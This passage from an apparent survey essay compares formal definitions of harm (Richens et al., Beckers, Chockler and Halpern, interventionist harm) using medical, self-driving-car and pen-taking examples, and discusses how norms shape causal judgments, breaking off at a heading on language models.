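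The harm-penalised utility is never needlessly harmful in this sense, whatever the environment, but this guarantee is less useful than it sounds because the theorem assumes that the agent has the correct causal model of each environment. The two environments in the proof produce identical outcome data, so an agent with only those data can't tell which one it is in. It would have to rely on the upper limit that the data place on harm, which is 20% for both drugs and so can't distinguish between them. The theorem also shows only that a damaging change exists, not how likely it is.

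Richens and colleagues tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms and the default action was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that reducing the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

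These large percentages correspond to small amounts of harm. At 19.3 mg, the paper's parameters imply an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale and an expected improvement of about 10 points, which is why λ had to be so large to change the dose. A patient counts as harmed only if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. Side effects aren't part of the utility, so a patient whose symptoms improved but who could no longer sleep would not count as harmed.

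### Causing someone to fall below a default

Beckers and colleagues use a definition of actual cause that Joseph Halpern developed from his earlier work with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. They state it as a contrast. One act rather than another caused one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold:

- The act and the outcome both occurred.
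- There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and switch to the alternative act, we get the alternative outcome.
- The cause contains no superfluous parts.

If the set in the second condition is empty, that condition is the but-for test. Holding some facts fixed lets the definition handle preemption. In the case of Batman's heart attack, let K be 1 if the cannonball kills him and 0 if it doesn't. The cannonball can kill him only if he is still alive when it arrives, and he isn't, so K is 0. If we hold K at 0 and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

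To get from cause to harm, Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, which is a level of welfare rather than an act. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** The person's actual utility is below the default.
- **H2:** There is an alternative act and a better outcome for the person such that doing the actual act rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

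The act *strictly* harms them if it also meets a third condition:

- **H3:** The outcome that would really have followed from that alternative act, with nothing held fixed, is no worse for the person than the actual one.

H1 deals with failures to benefit. If Robin's default is to have no golf clubs, Batman doesn't harm him by keeping his own, because Robin is no worse off than his default. If Robin were Batman's caddy and got a new set every season, the default could be higher, and in that case the same decision would harm him. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

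H2 is needed because the default may be unattainable. Suppose a patient's default is to be healthy, but surgery can at best relieve her disease temporarily. She remains below the default after a successful operation, but no alternative would have left her better off, so the surgeon hasn't harmed her.

### The car that hits the fence

The main example in their paper is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The manufacturer's rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over after an alert, but the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob suffers a mild injury. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and Bob's injury would have been much worse.

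Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and the default is 1. At first the model includes only two options for Bob's car, steering into the fence or doing nothing.

H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we hold fixed the fact that Bob did not hit the stationary car, and switch from steering to doing nothing. He then hits neither the fence nor the car, and his utility is 1. So steering into the fence caused him to be mildly injured rather than unhurt, and the car harmed him. But H3 fails, because if the car had really done nothing, Bob would have hit the stationary car and his utility would have been 0, which is worse than 0.5. The car therefore did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was justified because the alternative was worse.

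Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and been unhurt. To represent this, we add a third option, "alert the driver", which leads to a utility of 1 if Bob is right about his driving. In that case, an alternative would have left him unhurt, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The verdict changed because the model gained an option, even though the crash is the same.

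The formula of Richens and colleagues also gives two answers here. If the default action is doing nothing, the car did Bob no harm and gave him a benefit of 0.5. If the default is alerting him, the car did him a harm of 0.5.

This dispute is only partly factual. Tests in a driving simulator might show that nobody could take over and avoid the collision in eight seconds. In that case, alerting Bob would have led to the same crash as doing nothing, and the car would not have strictly harmed him. But if the tests support Bob, the manufacturer can still say that its safety standard ruled out the alert, so the alert was never an option. Beckers and colleagues claim only that their model shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, and don't try to settle the dispute.

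### How much harm?

In the sequel, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the harm relative to a given alternative as

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the person's actual utility, u′ is their utility in the better outcome and d is the default. The harm of the act is the largest value this takes over all the alternatives. Taking the smaller of d and u′ prevents a missed windfall from counting as a large harm. In the car example the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, with or without the alert.

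On this measure the mild drug harms 16% of patients and the strong drug 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues get 0% and 10%. The 16% are the patients who die after taking the mild drug but would have survived on the strong one, since 20% die on the mild drug and four in five of them are not allergic to the strong one. The 20% is presumably everyone the strong drug kills, including those the disease would otherwise have killed, because the drug preempted the disease as the heart attack preempted the cannonball. The strong drug is more harmful on both measures, but the mild drug does harm only on this one.

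Their disagreement affects how stable each verdict is as medicine advances. Suppose someone invents a third drug that cures everyone. The mild drug then counts as harming everyone who dies after taking it, so its figure rises from 16% to 20%, although its effects on patients haven't changed. If the default is no treatment, Richens and colleagues' figure stays at zero.

Adding up harm across people raises further problems. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, and the other harms only members of the same poor minority. The total harm is equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently. People also tend to mind more if a policy is certain to harm one identifiable person than if it spreads the same expected harm over everyone. One proposed fix is to reweight the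 probabilities of harm before adding them up, giving small ones extra weight. Beckers and colleagues point out that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them, so no single weighting matches all their judgments.

### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that the formula of Richens and colleagues always gives a harm of zero when an agent takes the default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed her. But clinical guidelines recommend the medicine, so prescribing it is the obvious default, and the formula implies that there was no harm.

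Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the proper thing to do. To find out whether the medicine itself is harmful, we should compare it with no treatment, which makes the allergic reaction a harm. To find out whether a negligent doctor harmed a patient, we should compare what she did with standard care. In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues answer that this doesn't determine whether the act did harm until someone picks a default, and that Richens and colleagues offer no systematic way to pick one. This is fair, but it also applies to the definition Beckers and colleagues propose, since they give no general method for choosing a default utility and say that reasonable people can disagree about it.

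Richens and colleagues object that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is not enough for harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. He would have died whatever the officer did. But suppose the officer had swum out and the first sharpshooter had still not fired. The soldier would have lived, because the second sharpshooter fires only if the officer stays. So by the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, the officer harmed him. Beckers and colleagues concede that theories of causation still have trouble with such cases, where people judge two stories differently even though they have the same causal structure, but they don't think the problem is special to harm.

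Richens and colleagues also have difficulty with cases that share a structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The equations are the same in both, but Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob in the first case and not in the second. To get this result, they distinguish total harm, which includes the effect of Alice's act on what Eve does, from direct harm, which leaves that effect out. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result by choosing which causal paths to count.

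The two groups also disagree about whether harm is a moral notion. If a thief takes Bob's money and a kind colleague replaces it before Bob notices, Richens and colleagues say that the thief harmed him. Beckers and colleagues say that nobody harmed Bob because he is no worse off than his default, although the thief may still be to blame. Beckers and colleagues also apply the word in this sense to forest fires.

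A more practical objection is that the definition of Beckers and colleagues can be hard to compute. To check for harm, a program may have to try every alternative act together with every set of facts it could hold fixed. With 20 other variables there are over a million such sets. The aripiprazole model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so a program can't list them all. Beckers and colleagues accept that the problem is intractable in general, but expect policymakers will usually work with simplified models of only a few variables. That may be true of policymakers, but it is little help to a machine that has to choose among thousands of acts. The verdict could also depend on how someone simplified the model.

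Richens and colleagues' formula is easier to use in machine learning, because a designer can subtract the harm penalty from an agent's reward at each step. They suggest this for systems that learn to adjust a patient's treatment over time, with standard treatment as the default.

### What a better model can supply

Both definitions depend on a causal model and a set of choices. A better model can supply the equations, the probabilities and the outcome of each option. For example, it can show how many allergic patients would have recovered untreated, or whether Bob could have swerved in time.

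Some of the other inputs are partly matters of fact. An agent could learn that American waiters depend on tips, or how much a patient values a longer life over a less painful one. But someone still has to decide whether to take what people expect as the baseline, and whose preferences to use. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a parent who refuses a child ice cream. Whether the refusal counts as harm depends on whether we use the child's utility function or the parent's. Someone also has to choose which options to include, which causal paths to count and how heavily to penalise harm.

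These choices can matter even when nobody disputes the facts. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and he dies. The hospital and his family agree that he would probably have lived if a doctor had read the scan. The family say the hospital harmed him. The hospital says using the system was the best policy, and that his death should be compared only with what could have happened under that policy. A more accurate model of the patient's brain would not show which of them is right.

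A default can also change as knowledge grows. If a designer tells a medical system to measure harm against whatever current guidelines recommend, then failing to prescribe a new drug becomes a harm when the guidelines adopt it, even though the drug works as it did before. If the default were "no treatment", the change in the guidelines would make no difference, but the system would never count a failure to treat as a harm.

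## Is there a fact about what would have happened otherwise?

Both formal definitions need a causal model that gives each patient's outcome under each treatment. No trial can supply one, because each patient goes through only one of the options. Enrolling more patients gives a more precise recovery rate for each treatment, but still shows only one outcome per patient. For a recurring complaint such as migraine, a doctor could try a drug on one attack and a placebo on the next, but this works only if the two attacks would have gone the same way under the same treatment.

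Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain for a while. If it has no effect on survival, anyone in pain might as well take it, but if it saves some patients and kills others, those with mild pain should consider whether the relief is worth the risk of being killed by the drug.

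### Limits on the share harmed

Much of the argument about harm in medicine uses one imaginary trial, in which 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it. The drug harms a patient if she would recover without it but not with it. Only 21% recover without it, so it harms at most 21%. It may harm nobody, because those 21% may all be among the 49% who recover with it. In general, if a share p recovers with the drug and a share q without it,

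max(0, q − p) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. A trial alone can't narrow them, because every value in the range fits the trial results equally well. Dawid and Senn (2023) show in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the range shrinks to a single value only if the outcome under one of the options is certain. For example, if everyone dies untreated, the drug can't have killed anyone who would have lived without it.

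Other evidence can narrow the range. Mueller and Pearl add a survey of patients who were free to choose whether to take the drug. Men and women have the same trial results, and 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among the men, 70% of those who choose it and 70% of those who avoid it recover. The choosers who recover therefore make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. But only 49% of men given the drug in the trial recover, so none of the avoiders would recover on it. Since 70% of the avoiders recover without it, the drug would kill 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of men. The women's survey figures are different, and the same reasoning shows that the drug harms no women.

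This calculation assumes that the survey and the trial cover the same kind of people, who respond to the drug in the same way in both. Dawid and Senn consider this highly implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, whose two parts had nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed at the start, and outcomes on the same drug differed between the parts.

Knowing how the drug works also helps. If it can kill only through an allergy that 3% of people have, it harms at most 3%. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study a weaker assumption, that the drug doesn't lower any type of patient's chance of recovery. In their example, adding an invented survey to the 49%/21% trial reduces the maximum harm from 21% to 16%, and adding the assumption reduces it to 11.5%. A doctor who requires three units of benefit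 for each unit of harm should prescribe this drug if it harms fewer than 14%, so the assumption settles her decision. However, data can refute the assumption but not prove it.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a different problem that occurs when there are more than two options. In their invented example, a patient with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Each of the six possible outcomes has a utility equal to its rank, from worst (1) to best (6).

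| | Outcomes (utility) | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 are cured, with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 are cured, without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a doctor switches to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm patients who develop extensively resistant disease but would otherwise have had latent disease. Half of all patients develop resistant disease, and up to a sixth of all patients may develop it when they would otherwise have died. The antibiotics therefore harm between a third and a half of patients and benefit the rest, so the doctor switches.

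Weak antibiotics harm the patients whom strong ones would have cured and who now develop resistant disease. Strong antibiotics would have cured half of patients and weak ones cure at most a sixth, so weak ones again harm between a third and a half of patients. The doctor switches again. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm everyone who would have had latent disease and isn't cured. That is between two thirds and five sixths of patients, even though each switch passed the doctor's test.

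The three treatments are like three dice with faces 1-4-4-4-4-4, 2-2-2-5-5-5 and 3-3-3-3-3-6. The second die usually beats the first and the third usually beats the second, but the first usually beats the third.

Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to the doctor's rule ignoring the size of each harm and benefit, so that escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the problem because it measures how much worse off each patient is. A patient's loss from going straight from no treatment to weak antibiotics can't exceed the sum of her losses at the two steps, so if both steps are acceptable under their harm-penalised utility, the direct switch is too. The example therefore counts against rules based on the number of people harmed, which are common in the medical literature, but not against every counterfactual measure. Richens and colleagues' agent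 does behave oddly here in a different way, sticking with whichever treatment is the default because the mean utilities are equal.

### Harm as a worse average

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition that Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) call "interventionist harm" in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients like this one have a lower expected (average) utility with it than with the alternative, such as standard care. A trial can measure both averages, and ranking treatments by their averages never produces a cycle in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. In the tuberculosis example, all three treatments have an average of 3.5, so none is harmful compared with another.

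However, the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. When Sawant and Stensrud also try utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics score 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment 4.2. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, and no treatment scores 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong antibiotics 5. Both scales keep the six outcomes in the same order, and a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments.

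The definition also can't distinguish a drug that has no effect on survival from one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. It classifies a treatment as harmful or not for a type of patient, rather than for a particular person. If a drug is good on average for patients like her but kills her, it was not harmful in this sense. Sarvet and Stensrud think this fits medical ethics, since a doctor who gives such a drug may have taken all due care.

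"Patients like this one" means patients who share the measured features that are known to be relevant. A drug may be harmless for adults in general until a new test shows that it harms carriers of some gene. If doctors could predict every patient's outcome under every treatment, the average for "patients like this one" would be this patient's own outcome, and the interventionist and counterfactual definitions would agree. Better knowledge brings the two definitions together as long as outcomes are predictable in principle.

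### Which definition should doctors use?

Sarvet and Stensrud report that Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang interpret "do no harm" to mean that withholding a drug from a patient it would kill matters more than giving it to a patient whom only the drug would save. Sarvet and Stensrud object that in both cases the doctor saves a life by choosing the only option that would save it.

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and calculate how many fewer patients would recover if doctors gave harm more weight than benefit. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. A doctor who requires three times as much benefit as harm won't prescribe it, because 49 is less than 63, which is three times 21. As a result, 21% of her male patients recover, when 49% would have recovered with the drug.

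Mueller and Pearl have a better argument about research. If someone found a marker for the 21% of men whom the drug kills, doctors could treat the rest and 70% of all the men would recover. Researchers couldn't tell from the trial alone that such a marker is worth looking for. Dawid and Senn reply that it would be better to find out which treatment each man wants. In this example, men who don't want the drug never recover on it and the others never recover without it, so a doctor who knows what a man wants can choose correctly by comparing ordinary recovery rates with and without the drug.

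In their reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud generalise this point and claim that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm. Watson and Beckers explain that trial and survey data prove that a drug harms some patients if and only if it lowers the average recovery rate of those who would choose it or those who would avoid it. The two approaches can still disagree about harms that the data neither prove nor rule out, and about how much weight harm deserves. Watson and Beckers answer the complaint that the share of patients harmed is unknowable by saying that a doctor only needs to know that it is small enough. In one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, the data show only that the drug harms between 0% and 12% of patients, which is enough for a doctor whose limit is 14%.

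Designers of learning systems need a figure for harm at every step. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) describe a system that learns a treatment policy and is penalized for the estimated share of patients who do worse than they would have done on a reference treatment. To estimate this share, they assume a correlation between each patient's outcomes under the two treatments. The data can't reveal this correlation, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose a treatment improves a score by one point on average, and scores have a standard deviation of one point under either treatment. Their formula implies that the treatment harms 24% of patients if the two scores are unrelated, 16% if the correlation is 0.5, and nobody if it is 1.

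Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of correlations. They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With a moderate penalty, the estimated harm rate fell from 26.8% to between 8% and 11%, depending on the correlation, and the average outcome fell by about 15%. The ordinary policy's estimated harm rate stays at 26.8% for every correlation, although by their formula it should vary, so the results may understate how much the correlation matters.

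### If physics is chancy

Peet and Pitcovski argue that there may be no fact to discover about what would have happened. On the standard view of counterfactuals, "if she had let go of the ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in every closest possible world in which she lets go. But on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that the ball would have stayed in the air. A world where that happens has the same laws as ours and the same history until she lets go, so it is as close as the others, and the statement isn't true.

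The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a woman dies at twenty. In most of the closest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life is good, with a value of 2, 4 or 6. In a few, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant pain, and the value is −10. No fact determines which of these lives she would have had, so no fact determines whether her death harmed or benefited her. Since almost any event has freak alternatives like these, the counterfactual account implies that hardly any event is definitely harmful.

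A natural reply is that "her death harmed her" is very nearly true, because it holds in almost all the closest worlds. Other replies change the theory of counterfactuals so that freak outcomes don't count. Peet and Pitcovski argue that all such repairs give the wrong result when the actual outcome is itself a freak one. In one of their cases, Alfi must get to New York within ten hours to avoid a punishment, and he can fly there in two or drive in fifteen. He catches his flight, and a freak quantum event makes it crash and kills him. Catching the flight harmed him, since he would otherwise have driven and lived. But if he had missed it, and we ignore freak outcomes, catching it would have got him to New York safely and in time, so missing it would have harmed him too.

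This result is less damaging if the freak event had nothing to do with Alfi. We can then hold the event fixed, so the plane crashes whether or not he is on board, and missing the flight would have been lucky for him. Watson and Beckers' models follow a similar rule, in which a chance event keeps its actual outcome unless the imagined change affects its causes.

But Peet and Pitcovski describe another case, in which the freak event couldn't have happened without the act. A woman's life is heading for a total value of −100 until something begins that would raise it to 150. An act stops this improvement but also makes possible a very unlikely event that raises her life's value to 200. The act benefited her by 50, since her life would have been worth 150 without it. But if the act hadn't been done, it would have been true that doing it would probably have left her at −100, so not doing it would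 have benefited her by 250. Not acting therefore looks like the greater benefit, although she is better off because of the act.

The conflict comes from comparing what actually happened in one case with what would probably have happened in the other. If we use expectations for both, the act is worse than not acting by 250 from either standpoint. This interventionist approach avoids both of Peet and Pitcovski's problems, but it implies that the act harmed a woman whose life went better because of it.

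Peet and Pitcovski think the best option is to reject the counterfactual account, but admit they know of no other account that explains why death harms people. The difficulty is limited, because freak events are so improbable that they make almost no difference to the expected value of an ordinary life. Larger chances matter more, as when it is open whether a patient would have survived her disease.

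Suppose a patient dies after taking a drug, and 60% of similar patients recover without it. If hidden features of her body determined whether she would have recovered without the drug, there is a fact about what would have happened, and better biology might reveal it. If her recovery would have depended on chance even given every cause, a complete model would give her a 60% chance of recovering, and there would be no further fact to find. Trial data can't show which is true. Watson and Beckers prove that deterministic and chancy models allow exactly the same combinations of outcomes.

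Models that involve chance can also give strange figures for harm. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a certain pill, and chance alone decides who recovers. In Watson and Beckers' models, the outcome without the pill is drawn independently of the outcome with it, so 25% of patients fail to recover with the pill but would have recovered without it. By the counterfactual definition, the pill harmed these patients, although it changed nobody's chances. Watson and Beckers suggest using a useless treatment like this as a benchmark when deciding how heavily to penalise harm. For the woman who died, it would be more natural to say that the drug deprived her of a 60% chance of recovery, which could be exactly true even if there is no fact about whether she would have recovered without it.

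## How far do judgements of harm depend on what is normal?

People can agree about everything that would have happened otherwise and still disagree about what caused the harm. Suppose a camper drops a lit match in a dry wood and the fire destroys a farmhouse. The fire needed oxygen and dry timber as well as the match, but almost everyone says that the match caused it and treats the rest as background. Philosophers call this causal selection. On the causal account, judgements of harm depend on what caused what, so causal selection affects them.

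People usually select whatever was abnormal as the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that if a fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, we would be willing to call the oxygen a cause. The choice also depends on who is making it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe a car accident that a traffic engineer attributes to bad road design, a sociologist to the pub near the motorway, and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up, though all three could be right about the facts.

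### The professor and the pens

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, tested whether moral rules affect what people pick out as the cause of an event. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, which leaves the receptionist with none when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). "Professor Smith caused the problem" averaged 2.2, and the same statement about the assistant averaged −1.2, although the two did the same thing and the problem would not have occurred without both of them.

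Justin Sytsma and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap. Halpern and Hitchcock report that the professor averaged 4.05, close to neutral, and the assistant 2.51. In a version where professors were allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant behaved the same way in both stories.

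"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The professor's act was abnormal only in the moral sense, because professors usually did take pens. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a version in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to but always did. People still tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, caused the problem. In another study, people with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia made opposing causal judgments about those who carried them out. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) found that norms of proper functioning, such as how a machine is supposed to work, have a similar effect.

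### When either cause is enough

Icard and colleagues found that the effect reverses when either event would have been enough by itself. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions the detector responds only to two people, and in others one person is enough. Suzy always follows the rules, but in some versions Billy is in the room when he shouldn't be. Each participant read one version of one of four such stories and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks, leaving 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

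| | Rule followed | Rule broken | Likely event | Unlikely event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes needed | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Either cause enough | 4.18 | 3.25 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Breaking a rule makes Billy seem more of a cause if it takes two people to set off the detector, and less of a cause if it takes only one.

Icard and colleagues explain this by how people imagine alternatives. When people imagine the situation without the cause, they check whether the outcome would have failed to occur (necessity). When they imagine it with the cause, they check whether the outcome would still have occurred if other things had been different (sufficiency). They imagine normal situations more often than abnormal ones. Let c be how normal the cause is, from 0 to 1, and let a be how normal the other cause is. Then

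strength of the cause = (1 − c) × necessity + c × sufficiency.

If both causes are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is a, so the strength is 1 − c + ca. With a = 0.5, the strength is 0.55 for a normal cause (c = 0.9) and 0.95 for an abnormal one (c = 0.1). If either cause is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is c, which is higher for the normal cause. The ratings in the table fit this pattern, but the experiments did not test whether people imagine alternatives in this way.

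### Omissions

Norms matter most for omissions, because a great many people could have prevented almost any given harm. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and they die, they would have lived if either he or the Queen of England had watered them. Both omissions pass the but-for test, but only the gardener's seems to have killed the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock give a medical example in which a patient stays ill because his assigned doctor forgets to give him his medicine, though any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have given it to him. If an agent counted omissions like those of the other 99 as harms, it would have to conclude that it was harming nearly everyone all the time.

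Philosophers disagree about omissions even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a homeowner is away in hot weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Some philosophers hold that only the heat caused their death, because omissions are never causes. Others hold that omissions are real causes, or causes of a secondary kind. Sarah McGrath's view is that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. (Whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it is a further question.)

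### Ranking possible situations

Halpern and Hitchcock represent these views with a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how typical or proper they are. To show that an event was a cause, we have to describe an alternative situation in which neither the event nor the outcome occurs. Halpern and Hitchcock also require this alternative to be at least as normal as what actually happened.

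For the neighbour, the alternative is that she waters the flowers in the hot weather and they live. If she had promised to water them, this is more normal than what happened, so her omission was a cause. If she had no reason to water them, it may be less normal, in which case her omission was not a cause. The ordering also grades causes, with a more normal alternative making for a stronger cause. In the pen story, it is more normal for only the assistant to take a pen than for only the professor to take one, so the professor is the stronger cause.

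The normality ordering does not change the equations or what would have happened otherwise. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), a companion paper, separates the ordering from the equations because social rules and moral norms can affect what is normal, while the equations describe how things depend on one another.

People can therefore judge two stories differently even when the same equations describe both. Suppose an assassin intends to poison someone's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. The victim survives if there is no poison, or there is antidote, or both, just as a fire starts if someone drops a match, or lightning strikes, or both. When someone drops a match and lightning also strikes, people are willing to call each a cause of the fire, but few would say that the antidote caused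 the victim to survive. A definition based only on the equations has to treat the two stories alike.

Halpern and Hitchcock start from an older version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us suppose that other facts had been different. If there had been poison, the victim would have survived only with the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause. (The modified version that Beckers and colleagues use avoids this, but it also doesn't count the match alone as a cause of the fire.) In the actual situation there is an antidote and no poison. In the alternative there is poison and no antidote, and the victim dies. In their 2011 paper, they give rank 0 to a situation with neither substance, rank 1 to a situation with one of them and rank 2 to a situation with both, where higher numbers are less normal. They conclude that the antidote was not a cause, but the actual situation and the alternative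 both rank 1, so the antidote should still count. The 2013 paper fixes this by letting situations be incomparable. The actual situation is abnormal because of the antidote and the alternative because of the poison, so neither is at least as normal as the other, and the antidote was not a cause.

They also mention that adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison solves the problem without norms. The antidote neutralised none, so it was not a cause of the victim's survival. Here a more detailed model makes the normality ordering unnecessary. But adding detail about water and roots wouldn't show why the gardener killed the flowers and the Queen didn't.

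### Why do norms matter?

One view is that norms are part of the concept of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock think there is an objectively correct set of equations once someone has chosen suitable variables. But they say judgments about what actually caused an outcome are mostly used to assign responsibility, and are the wrong place to look for objectivity. Mill would have disagreed, because he thought the real cause is all the necessary conditions together and that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to single one out.

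Another explanation is that people blame the professor and therefore exaggerate his part in the problem. This would explain the pen experiment but not the reversal that Icard and colleagues found, where people saw the rule-breaker as *less* of a cause. Blame may still play some part, since the effect was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, where people may have been reluctant to credit a wrongdoer. *Following the FAD* also presents evidence that the theory with a normality ordering gives the wrong answers for several variations on a simple story, and proposes to repair the theory by treating ordinary causal claims as claims about responsibility.

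Hitchcock and Knobe argue that causal judgments identify good places to intervene. The receptionist can solve her problem by getting professors to buy their own pens, without changing the rule for assistants. Others hold that causal judgments pick out relationships that carry over to other circumstances. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) points out that this rival view doesn't predict a strong influence of norms, whereas the intervention view does.

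Causation itself may not depend on norms, even if norms are part of our concept of it. McDonald argues in *Norms in Actual Causation* that one event causes another only relative to a range of possibilities. The professor caused the problem relative to the possibility that he took no pen, and the assistant caused it relative to the possibility that she took none. On this view, both causal relations are real, and norms only influence which one people talk about. This resembles Northcott's view that harm is relative to a comparison.

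Halpern and Hitchcock also notice a circularity that affects instructions to avoid harm. If the norm is "don't cause problems", we can't tell whether someone has broken it until we know who caused the problem. "Do no harm" is the same kind of norm. An agent that needs norms to decide which omissions are harmful has to get them from somewhere else, such as promises, job descriptions or what people reasonably expect.

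### Causation without defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reject the use of norms in causal models. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, sets out three of their objections. They think a normality ordering is unnecessary, because a good model already leaves out possibilities that nobody takes seriously, such as the Queen arriving with a watering can. They find it unclear, because several standards of normality can conflict, which lets theorists get whatever result they want. And they think the experiments reveal a bias in how people apply a norm-free concept of causation.

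Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation as more normal than the alternatives. They reply that people can give reasons for and against a ranking, as a lawyer would have to do in court.

Fischer replies that which possibilities we take seriously also depends on what we think is normal. Someone who believed that watering the flowers was the Queen's job would put her in the model and leave the gardener out, so the bias would affect the whole model and not only the verdict. Fischer accepts that Blanchard and Schaffer can handle stories that share the same equations, but argues that a separate ordering is still useful because it helps people see whether they disagree about facts or norms.

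His example is a 2017 report by Frontex, the European border agency, about deaths in the central Mediterranean. The report suggested that rescue ships near Libya encouraged smugglers to send people on more dangerous crossings, but also that the rising death toll resulted mainly from the smugglers' crimes. Fischer thinks one group's criticism of Frontex is most naturally read as disputing the causal model. Better data could show whether there would have been as many dangerous crossings without the rescue ships. But if there would have been fewer, people would still have to decide whether to call the ships or the smugglers the cause of the deaths. Smugglers break the law and rescuers save lives, so most people would probably name the smugglers.

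### Language models

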